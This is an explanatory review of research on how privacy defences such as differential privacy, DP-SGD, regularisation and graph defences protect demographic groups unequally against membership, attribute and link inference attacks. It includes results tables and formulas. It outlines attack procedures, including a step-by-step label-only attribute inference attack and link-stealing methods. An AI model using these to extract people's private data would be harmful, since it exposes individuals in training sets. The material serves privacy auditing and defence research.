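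Performance did not always fall most for Black people. With a simpler generator called MST, the AUROC of a single model at ε = 1 fell by 10.4 points for white women and 8.0 for Black men. For text, *Evaluating Differentially Private Synthetic Data Generation in High-Stakes Domains* (2024) reports that classifiers assigning diagnosis codes had larger gaps by race and ethnicity when the text generator used differential privacy (ε = 8), while gaps by gender were minimal.

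Developers who receive synthetic data can still try to make their own classifiers fairer. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested eight standard fairness methods on synthetic data from AIM, at ε between 0.05 and 20. The methods reweight or transform the data before training, change the training itself, or adjust the predictions afterwards. On average across the methods, the gap between groups in true positive rates fell by 12 percentage points and the gap in positive prediction rates fell by 9. The accuracy gap grew by 2 points on average and narrowed in only 40% of comparisons.

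Adjusting predictions afterwards gave the best balance between overall performance and the first two gaps. One such method changes uncertain predictions near the decision threshold in favour of the disadvantaged group. These methods need calibration records, and the main experiments used real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover. When Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the tests with privately generated calibration records, the same methods still performed best.

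## Do defences against membership inference protect every group equally?

Defences against membership inference rarely protect every group equally, but they usually help most the groups that were most exposed. Without a defence, attacks tend to succeed more often on minority subgroups. Differential privacy and strong regularisation reduce attack success towards chance for every group, so the gap between groups usually narrows. Some experiments have found the opposite, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measured leakage.

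### Leakage without a defence

Zhong and colleagues attacked neural networks trained on three datasets: US census records (Adult), criminal records from Broward County in Florida, and hospital stays in Texas. They split each dataset by gender and by race, and compared only people who shared a label. The attack was more accurate on the smaller subgroup in 11 of the 12 comparisons. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) also reports higher leakage for minority subgroups on all its datasets.

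Ten of the 12 gaps were small, between 0.3 and 2.5 percentage points. The two large gaps were both in the smaller income class on Adult, which, judging by the counts, is people earning over $50,000. Among these high earners, the attack was correct for 65.4% of women and 57.2% of men, and for 69.8% of non-white people and 57.3% of white people. Non-white high earners made up only 2% of the training data.

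Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Each test of the attack used a fifth of the data, which for the smallest Broward subgroup means about 50 members and 50 non-members. A single test on 100 people has a margin of error of about ten points. Zhong and colleagues averaged 25 attacks, which reduces the error, but they don't report margins of error. The pattern across 11 of 12 comparisons is more convincing than any single small gap.

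### Why smaller subgroups leak more

Differences in overfitting account for most of the gaps in attack accuracy between groups. Among high earners in the Adult dataset, overfitting (the gap between training and test accuracy) differed by 24.8 points between non-white and white people, and attack accuracy differed by 12.5 points. In most of the 12 comparisons, the difference in attack accuracy was roughly half the difference in overfitting. The simple attack that Yeom and colleagues analysed would produce the same ratio, since each point of overfitting raises its accuracy by half a point.

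Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model overfits some groups more because it memorises more about small subgroups. They scored each record by estimating how much its removal would change the model's loss, and the average score was higher for the smaller subgroup in the same 11 comparisons. But the attack was about equally accurate on individual records with high and low scores. If memorisation explains the gap between groups, this score does not measure it well for individual records.

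Zhong and colleagues conclude that a large difference in distribution between subgroups can outweigh a difference in size. Low-earning women on Adult were the only smaller subgroup that leaked less than the larger one, and only slightly (51.9% against 53.2% for low-earning men). The model's confidence scores differed more between these two subgroups than between the corresponding subgroups in the other datasets.

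One experiment compared random samples of records with noisy copies of the same size. The leakage gap grew as more noise was added. However, the experiment reused a model trained on the original records, so the noisy copies had never been in its training data, and this mismatch may account for some of the gap.

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, separated the two causes more cleanly with artificial data. The two classes were easier to tell apart in one group than in the other. The easier group always had 2,500 training records, while the harder group had between 100 and 2,500. The gap in vulnerability was largest when the harder group was smallest, but for neural networks a small gap remained even when the groups were the same size.

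They also proved exactly what a group's exposure depends on. Suppose the attacker knows which group a person belongs to and sees some feature W of the model's behaviour on that person's record, such as the loss. The best possible attack on group z then has an advantage of

max over T of |Pr(W ∈ T | member of z) − Pr(W ∈ T | non-member of z)|

where T is any set of values that W can take. This is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

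Average overfitting may not reveal this difference. Suppose that every training record in a group has a loss of 0.5, while half the group's records outside the training set have a loss of 0.1 and half have a loss of 0.9. Both averages are 0.5, so the model shows no overfitting on average. An attacker who labels every record with a loss of 0.5 as a member would still be right every time.

### People who break the pattern

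A group can also be more exposed because its members contradict a pattern that usually holds in the training data. If most photographs of waterbirds show water, a classifier can learn to rely on the background and then tend to misclassify waterbirds on land. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation. The model can fit the exceptions in its training data by memorising them individually.

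In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) measured leakage for these exceptions with an attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many models, some with a given record and some without it, then checks which group's confidence on that record is closer to the target model's. The table shows the share of training records the attack identified at a fixed false-alarm rate. Random guessing would identify a share equal to that rate.

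| Dataset | False alarms | Members found, typical group | Members found, group that breaks the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (photographs) | 3% | 3.1% | 30.9% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 0.1% | 0.27% | 4.6% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.1% | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.44% |
| FMoW (satellite images, 62 classes) | 0.1% | 7.5% | 6.3% |

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the attack did no better than guessing on the typical group, so nearly all the leakage it detected came from atypical groups. FMoW showed no such gap until Zhang and colleagues merged its 62 classes into four. This simpler task reduced leakage on average and for most groups, but leakage stayed at about 6% for one atypical group.

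Improving accuracy for the exceptions did not protect them. Zhang and colleagues tried group-robust training and retraining only the network's last layer, both of which raise accuracy for the worst-served group. The attack still found 31.1% and 33.2% of the exposed group's members on Waterbirds, and 4.6% and 4.8% on CelebA. The methods had not reduced memorisation, so a developer could narrow the accuracy gap without changing the leakage gap.

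On CelebA, where the network was pretrained, differential privacy with a smaller ε could reduce leakage for the most exposed group, but also lower accuracy. On Waterbirds, where the network started from random values, leakage hardly changed between ε = 128 and ε = 1.

The Waterbirds result does not show that differential privacy failed to protect the exceptions. At ε = 1, an attack that wrongly flags 3% of non-members can correctly identify at most about 8% of members, because the guarantee limits the ratio between the two rates to 2.7. Under ordinary training, the attack found 31%. If leakage was the same at every ε, it was probably already low at ε = 128. The attack may also have been weaker than it could be, because the attacker's comparison models were trained without differential privacy.

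### Three defences on census and hospital records

Zhong and colleagues tested differential privacy, weight penalties and dropout on their three datasets. The table shows the results for high earners on Adult, where the gap was largest.

| Defence | Model's test accuracy | Attack accuracy, non-white | Attack accuracy, white | Leakage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 69.8% | 57.3% | 12.5 points |
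| Dropout (20%) | 84.4% | 59.7% | 52.8% | 6.9 points |
| Weight penalty (strength 0.001) | 84.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% | 0.4 points |
| Differential privacy (ε = 5) | 82.9% | 52.1% | 51.3% | 0.8 points |
| Differential privacy (ε = 0.3) | 75.2% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 0.4 points |

At ε = 0.3, attack accuracy fell by 19.6 points for non-white people and 6.7 for white people. This 12.9-point protection gap almost eliminated the leakage gap. Much of the difference was unavoidable, because the attack on white people was originally only 7.3 points better than guessing. The defence removed 99% of the attack's advantage over guessing for non-white people and 92% for white people, so protection was nearly equal by that measure.

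The result at ε = 5 is more useful to a developer. About 75.2% of the people in the training data had low incomes, so the model at ε = 0.3 was no more accurate than one that predicted a low income for everyone, and it leaked little because it had learned little from the data. At ε = 5, the model was slightly more accurate than the undefended one, and the leakage gap still shrank from 12.5 points to 0.8.

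The weight penalty did as well as differential privacy here and made the model more accurate, though it provides no guarantee.

Zhong and colleagues use the model's confidence scores to explain the narrowing. Without a defence, the scores of minority subgroups differed more from those of the whole population. All three defences made the scores more alike, with the largest change for minority subgroups.

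Weak defences sometimes helped the less exposed group more. Among patients in the hospital records who had one kind of procedure, a weight penalty of 0.001 lowered attack accuracy from 72.7% to 61.8% for non-white patients and from 71.4% to 58.9% for white patients. The gap between the two groups widened from 1.3 points to 2.9. A penalty ten times stronger brought attack accuracy for both to about 51%. Dropout barely worked on these records. Even at its highest setting, it lowered overall attack accuracy only from 65.1% to 62.6%.

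The undefended hospital model also performed poorly. It was 91.8% accurate on its training data but only 64.9% accurate on new patients, slightly less than the 65.5% or so that always predicting the more common procedure would have achieved. Much of its leakage came from overfitting that a careful developer would have tried to remove anyway. The stronger weight penalty raised accuracy on new patients to 69.1%.

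### Why an earlier study found no pattern

*Privacy for All* found that differential privacy changed the gap in leakage between groups unpredictably. The team trained decision trees on Adult, Texas hospital records and two versions of the Broward records. To protect the trees, they added noise to the counts that determine each tree's branches and answers, trying values of ε from 0.01 to 100.

On the Adult dataset, the gap between groups shrank as ε fell to 1, then reversed direction and grew. On one version of the Broward records, the gap grew for both gender and race. On the hospital records, the gap between men and women was close to zero without differential privacy and reached 0.2 with it.

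The type of model may explain some of this, but the team also measured leakage differently. They compared recall, the share of actual training members that the attack identifies, which ignores false alarms. An attacker who knows nothing could label every woman a member and every man a non-member. Recall would then be 100% for women and zero for men, even though the attacker would be right half the time about each group if half of each were members.

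In Zhong and colleagues' results for low earners on Adult without a defence, recall was 97.7% for women and 84.8% for men, which suggests that women were much more exposed. But the attack also wrongly flagged about 94% of the women and 78% of the men who were not in the training data. Measured by accuracy, men were slightly more exposed.

The earlier experiments also showed this pattern. On one version of the Broward records, recall rose as privacy became stronger, while precision, the share of flagged people who were really members, fell to about 50%. The attack was flagging more people because it could no longer distinguish members from non-members. Some of the wider gaps in *Privacy for All* may therefore reflect which group the attack tended to flag, so they are weak evidence that differential privacy exposed one group more than another.

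### What the same ε guarantees each group

The limit that differential privacy sets on a group's exposure follows from its definition. Suppose an attacker calls a record a member with probability a when it was in the training data and b when it was not. If δ is zero, the definition requires

a ≤ e^ε × b

1 − b ≤ e^ε × (1 − a)

The first line covers the answer "member" and the second covers "non-member". The attacker's advantage is a − b. Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

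advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

A limit on an attacker's advantage that holds for each person also holds for the average over any group. The best possible attacker's advantage is never negative, since guessing gives zero. The leakage gap between two groups under the best attack therefore cannot exceed that limit.

Kulynych and colleagues proved this for each group and for the gap between groups, using the looser limit of e^ε − 1 from Yeom and colleagues. The table compares the two limits.

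| ε | Looser limit | Tighter limit | Highest possible attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1.72 | 0.46 | 73% |
| 2 | 6.39 | 0.76 | 88% |
| 10 | over 22,000 | 0.9999 | 99.995% |

Two groups covered by the same ε can leak very different amounts of information. At ε = 10, an attacker could in principle identify nearly every member of one group and do no better than guessing on another. Even at ε = 1, attack accuracy could be 73% for one group and 50% for the other. Adding a small δ, as DP-SGD does, hardly changes these numbers.

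Kulynych and colleagues also cite work showing that the limits on membership attacks can fail when training records are not independent. If a dataset includes several relatives, hiding one person's record does not hide what the other relatives' records reveal about that person.

Measured gaps are usually much smaller than the limit. On the artificial data, Kulynych and colleagues found no statistically significant gap in differentially private logistic regressions, even at ε = 10. But accuracy for the minority group fell by 5 to 45 points, depending on ε.

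Their tests on real data are less informative about whether differential privacy narrows the gap. They compared racial groups in the Adult dataset and in Texas hospital records, and again found no significant gap in private logistic regressions with ε between 1 and 10. But ordinary logistic regression had no significant gap on either dataset, so there was little for privacy to narrow. The clearest gaps were in neural networks, which they did not train with differential privacy. Fairness constraints also affected leakage, and in one case introduced a gap that ordinary training did not produce.

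### How the choice of audit can reverse the result

In a privacy audit, developers attack their own model to estimate how much it leaks. They can use information that a real attacker would lack, such as which records were in the training data. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran three audits on the same models and got different answers about whether DP-SGD widens the leakage gap between groups.

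All three audits predict that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, since the loss tends to be lower for training records. The global audit uses one threshold for everyone, the group audit uses one for each group, and the per-record audit uses one for each record.

An audit that uses a single loss threshold can confuse how hard an example is with whether the model was trained on it. In an invented example, image A is easy to classify, with a loss of 0.01 when it is in the training data and 0.05 when it is not. Image B is hard, with losses of 2 and 4. With a threshold of 1, below which an image counts as a member, the audit always labels A a member and B a non-member, so it is right half the time about each. With separate thresholds of 0.03 for A and 3 for B, it is always right about both.

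A per-record audit normally takes a great deal of computation, because the auditor has to train many models with and without each record. At 400 models per record, auditing 10,000 records would take 4 million models. Yang and colleagues instead used the same 400 models to audit all the records. They repeatedly split the records in half at random and trained one model on each half, so each record was in the training data of 200 models. On a sample of 600 images, this method gave group averages close to those from the full method, although results for individual images could differ noticeably.

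The table shows the leakage gap for handwritten digits, which is the difference in advantage, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed digits. The groups here are digits, not demographic groups.

| Audit | Ordinary training | DP-SGD (ε = 10) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 2.452 | 2.625 | +0.173 |
| Group | 1.248 | 1.254 | +0.006 |
| Per-record | 4.920 | 3.540 | −1.380 |

The measured gap was larger under DP-SGD in the global and group audits, though the increase in the group audit was too small to mean much. In the per-record audit, the gap was smaller under DP-SGD. Yang and colleagues argue that the global and group audits underestimate leakage and so lead to the wrong conclusion about DP-SGD.

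The per-record audit is closer to what differential privacy guarantees, because it compares models trained with and without the same record. The other audits may still be right about some attackers. An attacker who can train only a few models cannot work out a good threshold for each person, and might find the small increase that the global audit found.

The per-record audit also chooses each record's threshold after seeing the results, which inflates its leakage estimates. With 400 models, the best threshold would show an advantage of about 6 points by chance, even if the models revealed nothing about the record. Each record is audited with the same number of models, so the inflation should be similar across groups and mostly cancel out of the gap between them.

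Leakage gaps between demographic groups were also narrower in the per-record audit. This table gives them in percentage points, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset and groups | Ordinary training | DP-SGD, ε = 10 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by gender | 0.42 (85.0%) | 0.27 (84.9%) | 0.20 (84.8%) |
| Law school records, by race | 0.90 (89.8%) | 0.59 (89.7%) | 0.39 (89.6%) |
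| UTKFace (face photographs), by ethnicity | 1.75 (85.9%) | 1.19 (86.8%) | 0.24 (81.6%) |

The gap shrank at each step on all three datasets. On Adult and the law school records, accuracy barely fell, so the smaller gap was not just a result of the models failing. The gaps were below two points even without a defence, so no defence could narrow them by much. Yang and colleagues' own variant of DP-SGD narrowed most of them further.

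### False gaps in small groups

An audit can also report a gap in leakage between groups when the model leaks nothing. Kulynych and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that was the same whatever data it was trained on. It could not reveal who was in the data, so a reliable audit should find no leakage and no gap.

Two of the three attacks showed no significant gap between the groups. One trained its own models to learn how to recognise members, and the other used the average training loss as its threshold. The third attack used whichever threshold best separated members from non-members in each group, and it showed a gap that grew as the smaller group shrank. On another artificial dataset, this attack showed an apparent advantage of about 4 points for a group of 50 people.

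The error comes from choosing the threshold with hindsight. Members and non-members differ somewhat by chance, especially in small groups, and choosing the best threshold takes advantage of these differences. Yang and colleagues also set thresholds this way in their group audit, but their digit groups were all the same size, so small groups were less of a problem.

Auditors can check for false gaps by running the same attack on a model that ignores its data. Kulynych and colleagues also recommend training many models on different random splits and testing whether the differences between groups are larger than chance would produce. They trained 200 models for each method. On the Adult dataset, the attack had an average advantage of only 0.4% against a small neural network, but the differences between racial groups were statistically significant, so a low average does not rule out a small but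 real gap.

Such tests can also miss real gaps when a group is small. The smallest racial group in Adult had 353 people, and only about half of them were in any model's training data. Finding no significant gap for so few people does not show that they are equally safe.

### Attacks that identify different people

The choice of attack matters too. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* measures how much the training records that seven attacks correctly identify overlap. For any two attacks, the overlap is the number of records that both find, divided by the number that at least one finds. If two attacks each find 100 records and share 57 of them, the overlap is 0.4.

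In this study, each attack was run six times with different random seeds, and the records it found were combined. The overlap between most pairs of attacks was below 0.4, and it was generally below 0.1 when only records found in all six runs were counted. The average overlap between runs of the same attack was also below 0.4, except for one attack that involves no randomness.

These experiments did not compare demographic groups. Two attacks could find different people but the same share of each group, and so agree on the leakage gap. But an attack might be better at finding the kinds of records that are common in one group, and an auditor who ran only that attack would not know. Running several attacks, each more than once, gives a better estimate of who is exposed.

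### Machine unlearning

The same problem affects machine unlearning, which aims to remove a record's influence from a trained model, for example after someone asks a company to delete their data. Developers often check whether this worked with a membership inference attack. If the attack no longer identifies the record as training data, they treat it as removed, although another attack might still identify it.

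Minority groups could be more exposed after unlearning if the model had memorised more about them. The studies of memorisation above make this plausible, but they did not test unlearning. A check that averages over all the removed records could easily miss the problem. Suppose a developer removes 1,000 records, 20 of them from a minority group, and an attack is still 90% accurate on those 20 but only 50% accurate on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 50.8%, and the developer would probably conclude that the removal had worked. Checking each group separately would reveal the difference if the groups are large enough to measure.

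## Do defences against attribute and link inference widen the leakage gap?

Defences against attribute and link inference sometimes widen the leakage gap, but there is less evidence than for membership inference. In a 2023 study, a defence against attribute inference widened the gap on census data, though problems with the comparison make it unclear how much of the change the defence caused. In tests of link inference, where an attacker guesses whether two people in a network are connected, defences nearly always narrowed the gap, though some barely reduced the attack's success.

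### A penalty on what predictions reveal

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2021), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization*, proposed defending against attribute inference by training the model to depend less on its inputs. They measured dependence by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For an input attribute X and the model's prediction Ŷ,

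I(X; Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ | X)

H(Ŷ) is the uncertainty about the prediction, and H(Ŷ | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. Suppose half the people in a dataset are married, and a model predicts a high income for 50% of married people and 10% of single people. The mutual information between marital status and the prediction is then about 0.15 bits. If the model predicted a high income for 30% of each group, the mutual information would be zero, and nobody could learn anything about a person's marital status from the prediction alone.

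Dibbo, Chung and Mehnaz (2023), in *Model Inversion Attack with Least Information*, applied the penalty to one attribute at a time. Training then minimises

prediction error + λ × I(X; Ŷ)

The weight λ sets the strength of the defence, and setting it to zero gives ordinary training. Increasing λ makes the model's predictions less dependent on X but also less accurate.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for Jayaraman and Evans's experimental finding that differential privacy does little against such attacks.

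### Wider gaps on census data

Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, had already shown that attribute inference succeeds more often on some groups than others. Dibbo and colleagues designed an attack that needs less information, since the attacker sees only the predicted label and no confidence scores:

1. The attacker makes up a random record and submits copies of it that differ only in the hidden attribute.
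2. If the model gives every copy a different label, the attacker keeps them. Otherwise the attacker discards them and changes some of the other attributes.
3. The attacker trains a second model on the copies they kept, to guess the hidden attribute from the label and the rest of the record.
4. The attacker uses this second model on real people.

They ran the attack on neural networks that predict income from the Adult data, with and without the penalty, at λ = 0.01.

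| Attacker guesses | Group | Attack accuracy, without and with penalty | Leakage gap, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Men | 62.43% → 40.68% | 23.47 → 37.74 points |
| | Women | 85.90% → 78.43% | |
| Sex | Single people | 48.46% → 53.23% | 11.48 → 34.33 points |
| | Married people | 59.94% → 46.56% (or 18.90%) | |

The defence reduced the attacker's accuracy at guessing marital status by about 22 points for men and 7 for women. Women were already more exposed, so the gap widened. When the attacker guessed sex instead, the defence made single people more exposed.

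The paper reports an attack accuracy of 46.56% for married people, which would narrow the gap to 6.67 points. But its table lists the gap as 34.33 points, which requires an accuracy of 18.90%. Another measure in the table is also consistent with 18.90%, so 46.56% is probably a mistake.

Married people would still be at risk at an accuracy of 18.90%. Sex has only two values in these data, so an attacker who noticed that the guesses about their sex were usually wrong could reverse them and be right 81% of the time. Reversing the guesses about men's marital status would likewise raise accuracy from 40.68% to 59.32%. The gap between the sexes would then be 19 points, narrower than the original 23.

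The wider gap between the sexes may also partly reflect their different marriage rates. Across both sexes, attack accuracy fell from 70% to about 53%, close to the 52% an attacker would get by guessing "single" for everyone. That guess is right much more often for women, because far fewer women than men in the Adult data are married. A defence that left the attacker doing little better than this guess would therefore produce a large gap even if the model revealed almost nothing.

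It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the changes. Dibbo and colleagues trained their standard models on BigML, a commercial platform, but added the penalty to code from the Scikit-learn library. The accuracy they report for the undefended network is the same as that of the BigML network, so the defended and undefended networks probably differed in more than the penalty. The mutual information between a two-valued attribute and a two-valued prediction cannot exceed 1 bit, so at λ = 0.01 the penalty adds at most 0.01 to the loss. A penalty this small would not normally have such large effects.

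The income model's accuracy fell from 82.11% to 77.43% with the penalty on sex and to 78.62% with the penalty on marital status. Dibbo and colleagues describe these losses as slight, but the undefended model was only about 7 points more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. The penalty on sex removed roughly two thirds of that improvement, and the penalty on marital status removed half.

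### Survey data and two measures that disagree

The second dataset was the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth (NLSY), a US survey, with 5,096 people in the training set. The model predicted how people rated their lives, and the attacker guessed whether they had used marijuana. Dibbo and colleagues used two measures to compare groups. The first is the attack's accuracy on the most exposed group minus its accuracy on the least exposed group. The second is its accuracy on the most exposed group minus its accuracy on everyone.

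| Groups | Most exposed minus least exposed | Most exposed minus everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 6.62 → 4.59 | 5.79 → 7.89 |
| Marital status | 3.33 → 21.66 | 4.73 → 1.12 |

The two measures moved in opposite directions for both race and marital status. For marital status, the attack's accuracy rose from 68% to 76% on separated people and fell from 65% to 55% on people who had skipped the question, which increased the first measure. The second decreased because average accuracy also rose, from about 64% to about 75%, close to the accuracy on separated people.

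The first measure is smaller than the second in two of the four before-and-after pairs. This would be impossible if the first measure covered every group, because the least exposed group is never above the average. The likely reason is that Dibbo and colleagues used a statistical test to choose two groups to compare, and these were not always the most and least exposed.

Higher attack accuracy on this survey may not mean that the model leaked more. Only 18.9% of the people in the training data had used marijuana, so answering "no" for everyone would be right 81.1% of the time. The attack could become more accurate just by answering "no" more often. The undefended model was also weak, picking the right one of five ratings for only 33% of the people it had trained on.

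These experiments covered two datasets, one type of model and one penalty weight. They show that this defence can protect groups unequally, but they are weak evidence that it generally widens the gap. Dibbo and colleagues also tested fairness constraints, which did not reliably narrow the gap either.

### Correlation with the label

The attack's results on Adult suggest why some groups are more exposed. It correctly identified 7,565 married people and wrongly labelled 1,208 single people as married. The training data contains exactly those numbers of married and single people with high incomes, so the attack had in effect learned a single rule, that people with high incomes are married. It produced the same counts against a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. Almost nine tenths of the people it mislabelled were married people with low incomes.

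Kabir and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the correlation between the hidden attribute and the label. From each of two large datasets, they drew 19 training sets with different correlations. In US census records, the hidden attribute was marital status and the label was whether someone earned more than $90,000. In Texas hospital records, the hidden attribute was sex and the label was whether the patient had one of the ten most common procedures. Two standard attacks became steadily more accurate as the correlation rose from 0.2 to 0.9 in the census records and from 0.3 to 0.9 in the hospital records. Whether the correlation was positive or negative made no difference.

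They then drew nine more census training sets, strengthening the correlation for women while weakening it for men. The attacks did better on whichever group had the stronger correlation. This is more convincing than finding a link between correlation and exposure in existing data, because changing the correlation switched which group was more exposed.

The size of the effect follows from simple arithmetic. If half the people have each value of the hidden attribute and half have each label, an attacker who guesses the attribute from the label alone is right with probability

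(1 + |r|) / 2

where r is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.4 for men and 0.1 for women, the attacker is right about 70% of men and 55% of women, a gap of 15 points. The gaps that Kabir and colleagues measured between men and women in an undefended census model were 12.5 and 15.0 points, depending on the attack.

Dibbo and colleagues had earlier compared eight possible causes of the gap and concluded that no single one controlled it. But their test was less direct, because they measured the label's correlation with group membership, while the attack exploits its correlation with the hidden attribute.

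An attacker can use these differences without knowing the correlations. Kabir and colleagues submitted copies of each record with different values of the hidden attribute and compared how the model's confidence changed. In strongly correlated groups, these changes differ more between people with high and low incomes. They gave 51 groups, defined by US state, correlations between 0 and 0.5, then used this method to rank them. The ranking closely matched the groups' actual exposure, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match).

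On the Adult data, with its natural correlations, one attack was correct for 70% of people overall but 82% of people in the occupations that looked most exposed, which made up roughly a tenth of the dataset. Imputation, which does not use the model, was correct for 74% of people overall and 82% of the tenth most exposed to it when the attacker's data closely matched the training data. With poorly matched data, imputation was correct for about 65% of both groups. As in Jayaraman and Evans's tests, access to the model mainly helped attackers who lacked good data of their own.

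### A retest over many penalty weights

Kabir and colleagues retested mutual information regularisation with weights from 0.001 to 0.4. They used census records in which the correlation between marital status and income was −0.4 for men and −0.1 for women. The regulariser narrowed the leakage gap between men and women only at high weights, where the model lost a lot of accuracy.

The retest was also a fairer trial of the defence because it penalised information about the hidden attribute, marital status. Dibbo and colleagues had penalised information about the attribute that defined the groups. When their attacker guessed marital status, for example, the defence penalised information about sex, so it did not directly target the attribute being guessed.

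Accuracy falls because a model that ignores marital status, along with everything that indicates it, loses information that helps to predict income in these data. The attacks in the retest also use each person's true income class, which the attacker already knows, so no change to the model can hide what income class reveals about marital status.

A variant that penalised only information about the more exposed group did slightly better against one attack, but it could not close the gap without a large loss of accuracy. Although the retest covers only one dataset and one pair of groups, it and the arithmetic above suggest that a penalty on the model is a poor way to remove a gap that comes from the data.

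### Guessing who is connected

Some models, such as graph neural networks, learn from networks of people. They can predict something about a social media user from the profiles of that user and their friends. In a link inference attack, the attacker tries to tell whether two people were connected in the network the model trained on. These connections can reveal other private information. For example, if connections between gay users are easier to recover, an attacker can more easily guess someone's sexual orientation from their friends.

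In *Disparate Vulnerability in Link Inference Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied these attacks on three social networks: Facebook, the Slovak site Pokec, and Tagged.com, where the model's task was to identify spammers. Their attacker already knows 20% of the connections and learns from them how similar the model's predictions for two connected people tend to be. The table shows the attack's accuracy against one type of graph neural network without a defence.

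| Network | Two women | A woman and a man | Two men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 88.8% | 87.5% | 74.8% |
| Pokec | 68.8% | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Tagged.com | 56.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% |

Connections between women were the most exposed on Facebook and Pokec, but the least exposed on Tagged.com. In all three networks, the group with the lowest density was the most exposed of the three, and the group with the highest density was the least exposed. Density is the share of possible connections that exist.

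The way a graph network combines information helps to explain this. In the standard design, a friend's information enters a person's prediction with a weight of

1 / √(n₁ × n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of connections the two people have. If both have 4, the weight is 1/4, and if both have 100, it is 1/100. In a sparse group, each friend has more influence, so the predictions for connected people resemble each other more than those for unconnected people.

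Group size made almost no difference in these experiments, whereas smaller groups usually leaked more in the membership inference experiments above. Across 1,000 random samples from each network, the correlation between the number of connections in a sample and the attack's success was close to zero. The attack was less successful on denser samples, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.77. Zhong and colleagues also added or removed connections to make sparse groups dense and vice versa. A group's chance of being more exposed than the network as a whole was 32 to 64 percentage points lower when it was dense than when it was sparse. Changing the connections also changes how many friends people share, which affects exposure too, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of density.

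The attack did not require overfitting either. The Facebook model in the table was 86.0% accurate on its training data and 85.7% on other data, yet the attack was right 81% of the time overall.

These accuracies exaggerate the danger to any one person, because half the pairs in each test were connected, while only about one in 2,000 possible pairs in the Tagged.com data is. An attacker who checked every pair with 79% accuracy would produce hundreds of false alarms for each real connection.

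Uneven exposure extends beyond these three networks. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Uneven Vulnerability of Link Stealing Attacks against Graph Neural Networks*, gave a theoretical argument for it and found it in nine datasets. They also made attacks more effective by using a different strategy for each group.

### Defences for links

Zhong and colleagues compared four defences with one they designed. Two of the four, DP-SGD and randomised response, are forms of differential privacy. Randomised response randomly adds and removes names in each person's list of friends. The other two defences randomly change connections in the network, either once before training or repeatedly, with the changes building up. The leakage gap here is the average difference in attack accuracy between the three groups. These results are for Tagged.com, where the gap was widest.

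| Defence | Model accuracy | Attack accuracy | Leakage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 64.1% | 15.0 points |
| DP-SGD | 56.9% | 62.2% | 13.8 points |
| Randomised response | 57.1% | 55.8% | 12.9 points |
| Connections changed once | 58.1% | 56.8% | 9.2 points |
| Changes building up | 56.2% | 62.1% | 9.7 points |

These four defences narrowed the gap in 30 of 32 comparisons across the networks, models and attacks tested. The two exceptions were small, at 0.7 points or less. Many of the improvements were also small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single result.

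A narrower gap did not always mean better protection. DP-SGD made the attack slightly more accurate in five of its eight comparisons. In one test on Pokec, attack accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.6% while the gap shrank from 7.3 points to 6.8. Zhong and colleagues explain that DP-SGD adds noise to the model's parameters but does not change the network of friends. The model still combines friends' information, so its predictions for them remain similar.

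The defences also made the models much less accurate. Zhong and colleagues set the defences so that each left the model with similar accuracy, which was 56% to 58% on Tagged.com for a task with two possible answers. On Facebook, the same type of model fell from 85.7% to about 67%. For the defended models, they report only the overall attack accuracy and the gap, not the attack accuracy for each group. A narrower gap could therefore mean that the most exposed group became safer or that the least exposed group became less safe.

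## Can private training be changed so that no group pays more in accuracy?

Changes to DP-SGD can make the loss of accuracy from private training much more equal between groups, but none has done so on every dataset. In the best result with handwritten digits, the difference in accuracy loss between rare 8s and common 2s fell from 61 points to less than 2. Another team tried the same method on a similar task and still found a difference of 16 points. Most of the changes alter how clipping works, and one alters how often training uses each record.

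### Raising the clipping bound for everyone

The simplest repair is a higher clipping bound C, which removes less from groups with long gradients. But the noise in DP-SGD grows in proportion to C. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* expresses this trade-off as a formula. If a batch contains b examples from a group, the expected error in that group's average gradient is at most

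C/(bε) + (1/b) × Σ max(0, ‖gᵢ‖ − C)

where the sum covers the group's examples and ε is the budget for a single round. The formula assumes noise from a Laplace distribution, which is simpler to analyse than the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD. The first term is the error from noise, which rises with C and is larger for small groups. The second is the error from clipping, which falls as C rises and is larger for groups with long gradients.

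In the invented batch of 95 majority and 5 minority examples, raising C from 1 to 5 left the minority's signal-to-noise ratio unchanged and lowered the majority's.

The same paper tried higher bounds on a digit dataset with only 500 training images of 8s, at ε = 6.55. The table shows the accuracy lost to private training, in percentage points.

| Clipping bound | 2s | 8s | All digits |
|---|---|---|---|
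| 1 for every digit | 7.1 | 68.1 | 10.8 |
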